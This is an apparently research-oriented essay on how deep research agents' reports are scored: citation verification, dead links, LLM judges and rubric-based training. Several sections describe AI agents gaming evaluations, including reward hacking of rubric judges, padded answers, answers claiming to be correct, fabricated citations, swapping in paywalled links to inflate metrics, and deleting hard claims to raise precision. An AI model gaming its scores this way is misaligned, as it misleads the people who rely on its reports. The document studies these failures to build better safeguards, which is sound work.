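FACT's two verdicts are too few to distinguish Arden's faults. The source for the hill and valley routes contradicts the report, while the battery maker's page doesn't establish how long the batteries last, but FACT would label both claims "not support". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* uses three labels instead: supported, contradicted and insufficient. To save money, it has a small model summarise each page before the check. If the summary omits the only sentence that supports a claim, the check will label a good citation insufficient.

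### What splitting can destroy

Splitting can also remove the error the checker is supposed to find. "Electric buses lost more range on the valley routes than on the hill routes" is false, but a careless split produces two true claims, "Electric buses lost range on the valley routes" and "Electric buses lost range on the hill routes". "Because each kilometre is cheaper, replacing the whole fleet will save the town money" contains a true premise, a false conclusion and a bad inference. If the sentence is split at the comma, the checker passes the premise and never examines the inference.

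*DEER* measured part of this problem by comparing extracted claims with those that human annotators had marked. The annotators found 7.22 claims per paragraph. GPT-5-mini, reading 20 sentences at a time, found only 5.19, but another model judged that these covered the meaning of 90.7% of the annotators' claims. GPT-5-mini had therefore probably merged many of the claims that seemed to be missing into longer ones. GPT-5.2, reading 10 sentences at a time, covered 96.3% but cost almost 17 times as much.

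The remaining 9% matters more than it seems to, because someone reading the list can dispute a wrong verdict but can't tell from the list that the extractor skipped a claim.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Checkers of this kind can ask four different questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | What the checker needs | What it could find in the Arden report |
|---|---|---|
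| Does the cited page exist? | A web connection and an archive of old pages | Nothing, if all 60 links work |
| Does the page support the claim? | The text of the page | The battery claim and the reversed comparison |
| Is the claim true? | Evidence from elsewhere | The reversed comparison and the false conclusion about savings |
| Was anything essential left out? | Research of its own | The missing letter from the grid company |

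A claim can pass one of these checks and fail the next, as the battery claim does.

### Does the cited page exist?

Language models sometimes produce plausible web addresses that lead nowhere. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens by testing the links in answers that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called the link stale (a real page had since disappeared) if the archive had a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it had none.

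By this definition, each system invented 3% to 13% of its links, and 5% to 18% of its links didn't open. The table shows four of the systems alongside their FACT results.

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations | Links that don't open | Links that don't open and have no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
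| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 87.8% | 4.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

OpenAI's agent had far fewer dead links than Google's, yet its citation accuracy was slightly lower, so more of its failures must have come from real pages that didn't support the report's claims. The two studies tested the links at different times, so some pages that FACT could retrieve in 2025 may have gone offline before the later check.

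Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented links as lower bounds, partly because they leave out links to sites that block automated visitors. But another error could inflate the figures. A real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never copied it. If Arden's grid company took down its letter, a genuine link to it could be counted as invented. This error probably affects obscure local documents most, which are the kind a deep research agent is supposed to find.

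Dead links are fairly easy to repair. The researchers gave three models a small program that tests addresses, and let them correct their own answers to 435 expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano did much worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. These results don't show that the replacement pages support the claims, because an agent could pass the test by swapping a dead link for any live page on the same subject.

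### When the checker can't read the page

Some pages exist but are behind a paywall or block automated readers. With the repair program, 10% to 20% of the links in the final answers remained unclassified for reasons like these. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unclassified links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible. Counting unreadable pages as unsupported would therefore lower the scores of many sound citations, but leaving them out would give agents an incentive to cite pages the grader can't read.

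*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) proposes reporting several rates side by side. Suppose a checker examines 50 important claims from a report. The cited page fully supports 30 of them, partly supports 5 and doesn't support 5. The checker can't open the pages cited for another 6, and the remaining 4 have no source. The agent could then replace the links for the 5 unsupported claims with links to paywalled pages.

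| Rate | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim support | Fully supported ÷ all claims | 30/50 = 60% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Conditional support | Fully supported ÷ claims with a readable source | 30/40 = 75% | 30/35 = 86% |
| Assessment coverage | Claims with a readable source ÷ all claims | 40/50 = 80% | 35/50 = 70% |
| Missing binding | Claims without a source ÷ all claims | 4/50 = 8% | 4/50 = 8% |

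The trick raises conditional support by 11 points but doesn't change claim support. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* therefore makes claim support its main measure and never reports the conditional rate without assessment coverage. However, an agent that cites paywalled medical journals will score lower on claim support than one that cites free blogs, even if the journals are the better sources.

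### Does the page support the claim?

Estimates of how often citations support the claims they accompany vary widely. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. FACT's figures for deep research agents are mostly higher, from 78% to 90%. The result depends on which systems a study tests, how finely it splits the text and how strict its verifier is, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

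To learn where unsupported claims come from, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked inside three open-source systems. Each consists of several cooperating agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The study compared sentences from each agent with the material that this agent had received, and sorted the mistakes into four types:

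- a hallucination, which the input doesn't support
- reliance on input that had no citation
- a supported sentence that carries no citation of its own
- a sentence that cites some of its sources but not enough to support it

Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, a searcher that summarised all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points.

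Claims that combine sources are also harder to check. A better report for Arden might take an extra purchase price of €220,000 per bus from one page and a yearly saving of €20,000 from another, and conclude that the savings will take 11 years to cover the extra price. The arithmetic is right, but neither page contains the conclusion. FACT checks a statement against each page separately, so it could reject the claim twice. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by collecting all the relevant passages and asking whether together they support the sentence.

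Even then, the checker has to decide how much reasoning to allow between the evidence and the claim. The figure of eleven years follows from two numbers, but "Arden should wait" also depends on how long the buses last, what diesel will cost and how much the council cares about clean air. For this reason, *ReportLogic* evaluates arguments across the whole report, checking whether readers can see what supports them.

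### Claims without a citation

Agents, like human writers, don't repeat a citation after every sentence. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes a checker that allows for this by comparing each claim with all the sources cited in the same paragraph. A further step treats later mentions of a supported claim as supported too.

*DEER* goes further. It sorts claims into six types, A to F. Type A has its own citation. Types B and C have none, but depend on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph or in a previous one. The remaining types include remarks about the report's structure and statements with no source anywhere. For each sentence $s_i$, a model identifies the earlier sentences $R(s_i)$ on which it depends. The checker then collects the citations of all of them:

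$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

Here $C(s_i)$ is the set of citations attached to the sentence itself. In one of *DEER*'s examples, a cited sentence puts the efficiency of a new type of solar cell above 45%. The next sentence attributes this to layers of different materials and has no citation, so it inherits the first sentence's citation. If the model picks the wrong earlier sentence, the error does limited harm because an inherited page counts only if it supports the claim, but it can still cause a sound claim to fail.

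The example ends with a claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. It has no source, so it is type F, and *DEER* doesn't check whether it is true. *DEER* checks uncited claims only if their source appears elsewhere in the report, so this part of the test can miss an invented fact that has no source.

The benchmark has 50 tasks in 13 fields. GPT-5.2 grades each report's quality on 101 fixed criteria, with guidance from experts in the field, and GPT-5-mini checks the claims. Scores run from 1 to 10, and evaluating a report costs about $0.50 to $1.00. The results for reports GPT-5.2 wrote with and without web search show why it helps to score both quality and claims.

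| Dimension | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilling the request | 5.54 | 5.50 |
| Soundness of the analysis | 6.21 | 6.05 |
| Structure | 7.20 | 7.13 |
| Information integrity (from the claim check) | 2.11 | 5.57 |
| Information sufficiency (from the claim check) | 4.16 | 6.17 |

The two sets of reports score almost the same on the criteria, with the set written without search slightly ahead, but the claim check separates them clearly. The reports written without search give readers little help in verifying their claims, and the quality scores don't reflect this. The result doesn't prove that these reports contain more false statements, since a model that can't search has trouble citing real evidence even for what it knows.

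### Is the claim true?

A report can cite every source faithfully and still be wrong, because the sources are outdated or mistaken. *DREAM* calls the belief that good citations make a report correct the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy". It attributes the problem to the usual judge only reading what it receives, while a deep research agent can search, compare sources and find out today's date. *DREAM* therefore proposes capability parity, the principle that an evaluator should have abilities similar to those of the agent it evaluates.

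In *DREAM*, a language model with search tools first researches the user's question without seeing any report. It turns the essential facts it finds into yes-or-no questions about whether a report covers them. It also writes questions about reasoning, each with a plan for what to extract from the report and what to compare it with. For a request about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one question was whether the report gave the current deadline of January 23, 2026. RACE's criterion required only that the report provide the deadline, so an old date could satisfy it.

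A separate procedure extracts the report's claims and searches for evidence on each, whether or not the report cites a source. It words the searches neutrally, because a query that states the claim would tend to find pages that repeat it. To test Arden's battery claim, it might search for "electric bus battery service life" rather than "electric bus batteries last twelve years". Other procedures check the report's citations and the reputation of the websites it cites.

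Giving the evaluator a search tool improved its questions. People rated them for relevance, clarity and whether someone could verify the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, coverage questions from a language model without search averaged 0.79, and those from an agent with search averaged 0.92. For reasoning questions, the averages were 0.70 and 0.93.

*DREAM* then tested whether its scores fall when a report gets worse in a known way. For each of 20 questions on fast-changing subjects, the researchers generated one report with information from December 2025 and two that simulated older knowledge.

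| Knowledge in the report | DREAM's coverage score |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | 22.34 |

RACE's comprehensiveness score was almost the same for the current reports (50.02) and those from January 2025 (50.04). The comparison somewhat favours *DREAM*, because its questions contain recent facts that an older report couldn't include. But a council that asked about current subsidies for electric buses would want this kind of question.

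To test how the metrics handle false facts, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a correct claim with a supporting citation and a plausible false claim with a citation that matched it equally well. As the researchers replaced more of the correct claims with false ones, FACT's score stayed the same, while *DREAM*'s factuality score fell roughly in line with the true share of errors. FACT's result was almost inevitable because the false claims had matching citations by design. The experiment therefore demonstrates the fallacy clearly but gives little evidence of how often agents meet such sources in practice. Fifteen pairs are also too few to measure the accuracy of *DREAM*'s fact-checking precisely.

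A third experiment used ten questions, each with a sound report and a fluent copy that contained flaws such as circular arguments. *DREAM*'s reasoning score was about 40% lower on average for the flawed copies. RACE's score was only about 9% lower, and it sometimes scored the flawed copy higher. This is encouraging for detecting faults like Arden's false conclusion about savings, where the argument is flawed even though each page may be fine.

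*DREAM* also found a mismatch between truth and citation support when it graded three open-source agents. LangChain's agent had the best citation score, 15.92 out of 100, but the lowest factuality, 44.64. Hugging Face's Smolagents agent had the highest factuality, 58.15, but cited so little that its citation score was only 4.78.

### When the web is wrong too

An evaluator with a search engine can find the same bad pages as the agent. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* studies how misleading documents lead agents to false conclusions. Under one of its prompts, a model judges whether a document is genuine by searching for evidence that supports the document's central figures and checking that the institution named in it publishes such work. If the model finds no corroboration anywhere, it classifies the document as misleading.

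Requiring a second source makes sense for a sensational statistic from an unknown institute, but it is risky for local facts. Arden's grid company may be the only source for the limit of six buses a night, so a checker following this rule could reject the most important fact in the case. The rule could also mislead in the other direction, because twenty websites that copied one false press release would look like strong corroboration. Counting sources helps only if the checker also finds out where each one got its information.

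Search also makes evaluation slower and more expensive, and the results can change with the search service, as *DREAM* acknowledges. Wu and colleagues limit the time and expense by checking selectively. For each criterion, their judge may request one narrow check of a quoted passage, and only if the answer could change the mark. This would suit Arden's claim about savings, because the whole recommendation depends on it. But it would miss a false detail if the judge didn't request a check of it.

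### Was anything essential left out?

All methods that start from the report's own claims share a weakness that an agent can exploit by writing less. The Arden report makes 200 claims, 190 of them correct, and contains 19 of the 20 facts that a good answer needs. An overcautious agent might delete every claim that is hard to verify and keep statements such as "Arden runs 24 diesel buses from a single depot".

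| Version | Claims | Correct | Precision | Essential facts | Coverage | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 190 | 95% | 19 of 20 | 95% | 95% |
| After the deletions | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2 of 20 | 10% | 18% |

The useless version scores higher if precision is the only measure. FACT's count of effective citations offers some protection, because the useless version would have far fewer of them. But the count treats every supported fact alike, so an agent can raise it again by adding dozens of easy facts about the history of the bus. Google's agent averaged 111 effective citations per report, but that number can't show whether a report included the fact its reader needed.

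Measuring a report's coverage requires a list of what it should contain. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) built LiveDRBench, which scores both the precision and the recall of an agent's claims. OpenAI's agent did best, with an $F_1$ of 0.55. Agents made only about half of the searches needed to find the required information, so they probably never looked for much of what they missed.

*DREAM*'s coverage questions are the most promising of these checks for Arden, because the evaluator does its own research before it reads the report. It might find the grid company's letter and check whether the report mentions the charging limit. It might also miss the letter for the same reason the agent did, especially if both use the same search engine and start with the same obvious queries, and the report would then get full marks for coverage. Only people who already know what there is to find,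 such as the designers of a fixed document collection, can measure how often this happens.

### A language model again

The verifier that compares a claim with a page is a language model, and it makes mistakes. On claims that experts had labelled, *DEER*'s verifier reached an $F_1$ of 91.6% when it read whole pages and checked up to 20 claims at a time, and 87.3% when it read only the passages that seemed relevant. *DEER* uses the second method, which costs about a quarter as much.

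Claims are harder to check when the labels make finer distinctions. Hirsch and colleagues compared their method with human annotators on 50 sentences, using six possible labels. The method matched the annotators' label in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. Two annotators working separately had a kappa of 0.71, so people also found some cases difficult.

Even a fairly accurate verifier can distort a report's measured precision. Suppose it rejects 85% of false claims but also 10% of correct ones. Of Arden's 10 false claims, it would reject 8.5 on average, and of the 190 correct ones, it would reject 19. The report's measured precision would be 172.5/200, or 86%, instead of 95%, and more than two thirds of the rejected claims would be correct. Comparing that 86% with another agent's 88% would be pointless without knowing the verifier's error rates.

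The same verifier is much more useful for choosing which claims a person should check. Someone at Arden's council could check only the 28 or so rejected claims, about a seventh of the 200, and would find eight or nine of the ten errors.

A language model that verifies single claims has only some of the problems of one that judges whole reports, mainly because a person can check its verdicts. When a judge gives a 5,000-word report 8 out of 10, a reader can't tell which sentences it examined or what would prove the score wrong. A verifier's verdict concerns one sentence and a page or two of source text. If the verdict includes the passage it is based on, a person can compare that passage with the sentence and overrule the verdict. People can check whether the battery maker's page gives a service life without agreeing on what makes a good report.

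A model that confuses selenate with selenite while writing may still confuse them while checking, and a person who looks only at the rejected claims won't notice the error. Checking a random sample of the accepted claims would show how common such errors are.

Tracing evidence also takes time. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026, *From Fluent to Verifiable*) argue that the main effort in using a research report has shifted from reading it to finding out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where its sources conflict. They propose measuring the effort needed to audit a report as a property of the report itself. Checking the battery claim takes one click and reading a short page, but checking a claim that combines findings from several long papers would take far more effort.

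## What happens when agents are trained or chosen by these scores?

Suppose an LLM judge adds a point to any report that contains a table. A developer comparing two agents with this judge may never notice the extra point, because both agents usually include tables. But an agent trained on the judge's scores will probably learn to put a table in every report, whether or not it helps the reader.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score for a text $y$ as a sum:

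$$S(y) = Q(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q$ is the text's true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A developer who optimises $S$ hopes to raise $Q$, but $S$ also rises if the agent learns to increase $B$. It is called reward hacking when $S$ rises this way while $Q$ stays the same or falls.

The harm depends on how the developer uses the score. Training on it changes every report the agent writes afterwards, while using it to choose the best of several drafts affects only one report. Submitting several versions of an agent to a benchmark and publishing only the best result may raise the published score without improving the agent.

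### Choosing the best of several drafts

Suppose an agent writes $n$ drafts of the Arden report and delivers the one with the highest score. If the drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_Q$, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$, and both are independent and normally distributed, the average gain in true quality is

$$m_n \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

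where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight drafts, $m_n$ is about 1.42. If both standard deviations are one point, the winning draft scores 2.0 points above the average draft but is only 1.0 point better. The choice helps, but the winner's score exaggerates how much. It also can't help with the grid company's letter if none of the eight drafts mentions it.

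DeepResearch RewardBench, the November 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests how well models make such choices. It has 331 groups of reports: 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. Within each group, report lengths differ by at most 10%, excluding web addresses, so a judge can't do well by picking the longest report. The table shows six of the 19 models.

| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Best of four | Exact order of four |
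|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs but one of the weaker LLM judges at picking the best of four. Judges in REFLECT also did worse when they had to choose among several versions. With only 33 groups of four, each group accounts for three percentage points, so small differences in the last two columns mean little.

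The Llama model is a reward model, a classifier that outputs a number instead of text. Developers often use reward models to train chatbots, but none of the nine tested picked the better report in more than 68% of pairs.

When LLM judges scored each report alone, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points, largely because so many of the scores were 80 or 85. This matters for training, which often requires a separate score for each report.

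Liu and colleagues read 52 wrong judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of these, 33 came from using criteria outside the benchmark's rubric, four from gaps in knowledge, four from tolerating bad sourcing, and four from favouring structure or length. The model gave no reasoning for the other seven.

The sourcing errors are the most worrying when a judge is used to choose between drafts. Gemini chose a report with no references partly because it contained specific figures, such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though it flagged that the citations might not be real. If an agent wrote eight drafts and one contained invented figures like these, a judge like this might pick that one.

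The benchmark's labels come largely from two other LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro (using RACE) and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 also helped with an early stage of the scoring, which may have inflated its own results. Three annotators then ranked the reports in each group. Their agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion, and they discarded groups on which they couldn't agree.

Some of the 33 errors about criteria may also be reasonable differences in priorities, because the judges hadn't seen the rubrics.

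### Publishing the best of several submissions

A company can raise its published score by submitting many versions of a system, even if they are all equally good. If noise gives each score a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest of $K$ scores will on average be $m_K \sigma$ too high.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates this gain for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. According to research it cites, developers tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 there before launch and published only the top score. The table gives the expected gain from 27 submissions, measured in Elo points, the units of a rating scale from chess.

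| Method of scoring | 4,676 comparisons (median of 163 per model) | Projection for 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One LLM judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

A 56-point lead means winning about 58% of comparisons. More votes can't remove the effect of relying on one judge and one prompt, so the projected gain with a single LLM judge is still 41 points.

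These figures come from comparisons of chatbot answers, so the gain on a benchmark for research reports could be much larger or smaller. By the same formula, if an agent's total score varied between submissions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten submissions would score about 0.8 points too high, which could reorder the closely matched agents at the top of DeepResearch Bench.

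### Rubrics as rewards

In training, a judge scores thousands of reports, and the agent changes after each batch. Most of these systems use rubrics for the scoring.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, have a model research each training question on the web before it writes the rubric. It collects facts, constraints and common mistakes, then turns them into yes-or-no criteria. The agent writes several reports on the question, and a judge marks every criterion. A report's reward $R_i$ is the share of criteria it meets. A method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares it with the rewards of the other reports on the same question:

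$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training reinforces what the agent did in reports with a positive $A_i$ and discourages what it did in those with a negative one.

Suppose a judge finds that four reports for Arden meet 6, 7, 7 and 8 of ten criteria. Their values of $A_i$ are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If the judge were equally lenient with all four, this would cancel out. But suppose the last report earned its eighth point for a sourced figure on battery life, and the judge missed that the link leads to a page about the warranty. With a correct verdict, the report would have tied with two others at 7. Because of the mistake, training reinforces it the most.

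The direction of a judge's errors matters more in training than in measurement. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a citation in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* The judges' $F_1$ scores for deciding whether the source supported the claim were too close to separate, but some judges accepted bad citations much more often than others. Wrongly accepted citations can offset wrongly rejected ones in an average score, but during training each wrong acceptance rewards the agent for a bad citation. Leung and colleagues didn't train an agent with these judges, so the size of the effect is unknown.

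Mei and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 questions with rubrics written by GPT-5. It scored 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench, 3.2 points above the best comparable agent. They also had the agent write the rubrics for its own training, and the third round of this gave the best overall results of all their versions. This method removes the need for a stronger model to write the rubrics, but an agent that omits a topic such as the grid connection from its report may also omit it from its rubric.

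Over time, an agent can also find the weaknesses in a fixed rubric. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the rubrics during training. A model first searches the web and writes criteria that stay in use throughout. At every step, it reads the agent's latest reports and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, a new criterion can penalise an agent for copying text word for word from its sources to make its citations look more precise. The system drops any criterion on which all the reports get the same mark and keeps those that separate the reports best. Without the new criteria, average performance was up to two points lower.

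Some developers have brought text matching back as part of the reward. In *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026), the agent plans the report as a set of branches, each with key points to cover. Its reward for a branch depends on embedding similarity and on how many of the key points' words appear in the text. A separate LLM judge scores the final report. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can give too much credit to incomplete content. Counting matching words, as ROUGE-1 does, would also give full credit to Arden's reversed comparison.

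### Questions built from known documents

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues start with a collection of documents instead of a question. A research agent explores the collection and writes a question and a verifier for the answer. To keep search realistic, the system also downloads web pages that an agent would probably look for. The agent in training then searches this local copy instead of the live web, which cuts search costs by a factor of 260.

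This approach could help with omissions. If the collection contained the grid company's letter, the question writer could find it and build a verifier that checks for the limit of six buses a night. The agent would then lose reward for missing the letter. The verifier can only check for what the question writer found, but the writer has more information than the agent starts with.

The resulting model, DR-Tulu2-4B, averaged 49.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open research agent. Some of these benchmarks, including BrowseComp, have short answers, so the average is better evidence that the agent finds information than that it writes sound reports.

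### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from medical and scientific answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

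A stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault.

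In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model's rubric score on medical questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The paper blames the way rubrics add up points, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important advice by collecting easy points elsewhere.

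The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in a group. For Arden, a group might consist of the charging limit, the date of the new connection and a timetable that fits both. A report that left out the charging limit would get no credit for the group. In the medical experiment, this method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI model applied those criteria, so the results don't show what clinicians would have preferred. The harm also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

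Other shortcuts are cruder. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. This filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured and raised the score, but the agent was no better at identifying defects. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned credit by claiming to be correct. At one point in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric no longer separated them on those prompts.

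Fabricated citations may be another case of reward hacking. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared language models before and after the later stages of training, which teach them to follow instructions and produce answers people like. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple scoring model given only surface features, such as the number of citations, scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because the models may just have been following the instruction to give citations, and the study didn't test the effect of changing the reward.

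Developers can look for reward hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the answers every 20 steps. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, that is a warning sign, because a constant bias in either judge can't cause it. The second judge can still share some of the first one's blind spots.

There is little direct evidence on whether deep research agents learn to exploit their judges. Shao and colleagues report that higher training rewards didn't always lead to higher benchmark scores. When they trained DR Tulu with one general rubric for all questions, its score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 73.4 to 80.6, but its scores on the other three benchmarks fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

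The full method, with criteria that changed during training, raised scores on all four long-form benchmarks. Accuracy on short factual questions also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%, although this stage of training used only long-form questions. Better style alone can't easily explain that gain, so the agent probably got better at finding facts. But LLM judges scored all four long-form benchmarks, so the results can't show whether the reports became more accurate or whether experts would prefer them. To find out, experts would have to check reports the same agent wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which.

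## What would a verifiable scoring standard have to cover?

A score is verifiable if a second person with the same materials can retrace each mark and find any point where they disagree. The materials are the request, the report, its sources, the grading rules and a record of how the grader applied them. Suppose a grader takes a mark off the Arden report because the battery maker's page doesn't give a service life. Someone who objects can check the archived page and the rule, and may find that the grader missed a sentence or decide that the rule is too strict.

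A mark can be verifiable without being objective. Two graders can disagree about whether a passage is confusing, but if each gives a reason and points to the words, a third person can see why they disagree. An automatic mark isn't necessarily verifiable, since nobody can retrace how an LLM judge reached a bare score. A verifiable mark also isn't necessarily valid, since anyone can recompute a ROUGE score, but it is weak evidence of quality.

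*Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of prompts that assign an AI agent a profession, describes its scoring rules but doesn't release its grading scripts or the agents' outputs, and it acknowledges that readers can't audit the results without them. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, prints its rubric exactly as the grader used it. One part of the rubric gives a score of 0 to a run with no checkable target, while another part gives it 1. This contradiction alone could lead two careful graders to different scores, but because the rubric is public, readers can trace the difference to the rule instead of mistaking it for noise.

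Shared rules for such records are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST released for comment in early 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

### What to mark in a report

Each of the seven requirements below needs its own marks.

| Requirement | Unit to mark | Evidence needed | What remains a matter of judgement |
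|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | One claim | Independent evidence about the claim | Which source to trust when sources conflict |
| Citation support | One claim and the pages it cites | The text of those pages | How much inference to allow between page and claim |
| Coverage | One essential fact or analysis | A list drawn up without seeing the report | What is essential |
| Validity at a stated date | One claim that can go out of date | Dated sources and a cutoff date | How old a figure may be |
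| Soundness of inference | One step from premises to a conclusion | The premises and any fact that would break the step | Whether unstated assumptions are reasonable |
| Honest uncertainty | One claim and the confidence it expresses | The strength of the evidence, including conflicts | Whether "probably" is the right word |
| Fit to the request | One instruction or limit | The request and any priorities the user confirmed | What the user meant by a vague word |

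Dates can be checked quite precisely. One task that Wu and colleagues used in CompareDR required research from before May 2024. A report on housing and health relied on a study that its reference list dated only "2024". The journal's records showed that the study came out on 27 September, and the report's mark for keeping to the cutoff fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

A scoring standard has to penalise both overconfidence and unjustified doubt. "The batteries will last twelve years" is too confident if the only evidence is an eight-year warranty. But if graders penalised only overconfidence, an agent could avoid losing marks by putting "may" in front of every claim. An honest negative result should also earn credit. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark for research judgement, scores the value of an experiment from 0 to 3, and a well-supported finding of no effect can earn a 2 or a 3.

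A scoring standard would also have to set the burden of proof. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant and a procedure for grading its work from 0 to 4. A judge can give a 4 only if there is positive evidence that the work is right; noticing no problem isn't enough. The judge also can't assume that an analysis took place just because the report describes one.

In the same procedure, the judge draws up a checklist from each request before scoring and labels every item central or supporting. A checklist like this can't include claims that the agent introduces, such as Arden's promised savings. A simple rule would cover them by treating a claim as central if the recommendation would have to change were the claim false. Graders may apply the rule differently, but they can explain their answers.

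### What to record about the scorer

The record should begin with the judge's exact version, settings, prompts and full output. *K-Dense BYOK* freezes the prompts, rubric, checklists and judge settings before scoring starts, so nobody can adjust them to help a favoured system. If the rules need to change after the first results, *Best Practice* (2026) from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends recording what changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It also recommends using the same criteria and graders for all systems.

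Each score needs repeated runs and a confidence interval. *ViDR* (2026), which studies reports with images, had its judge score a sample of reports three times and measured how often the three scores stayed within half a point of one another. But repeating runs with one prompt and one judge isn't enough because, as Messing points out, standard confidence intervals don't account for variation from the prompt's wording and the choice of judge. More data can make the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a score that a different prompt would have changed.

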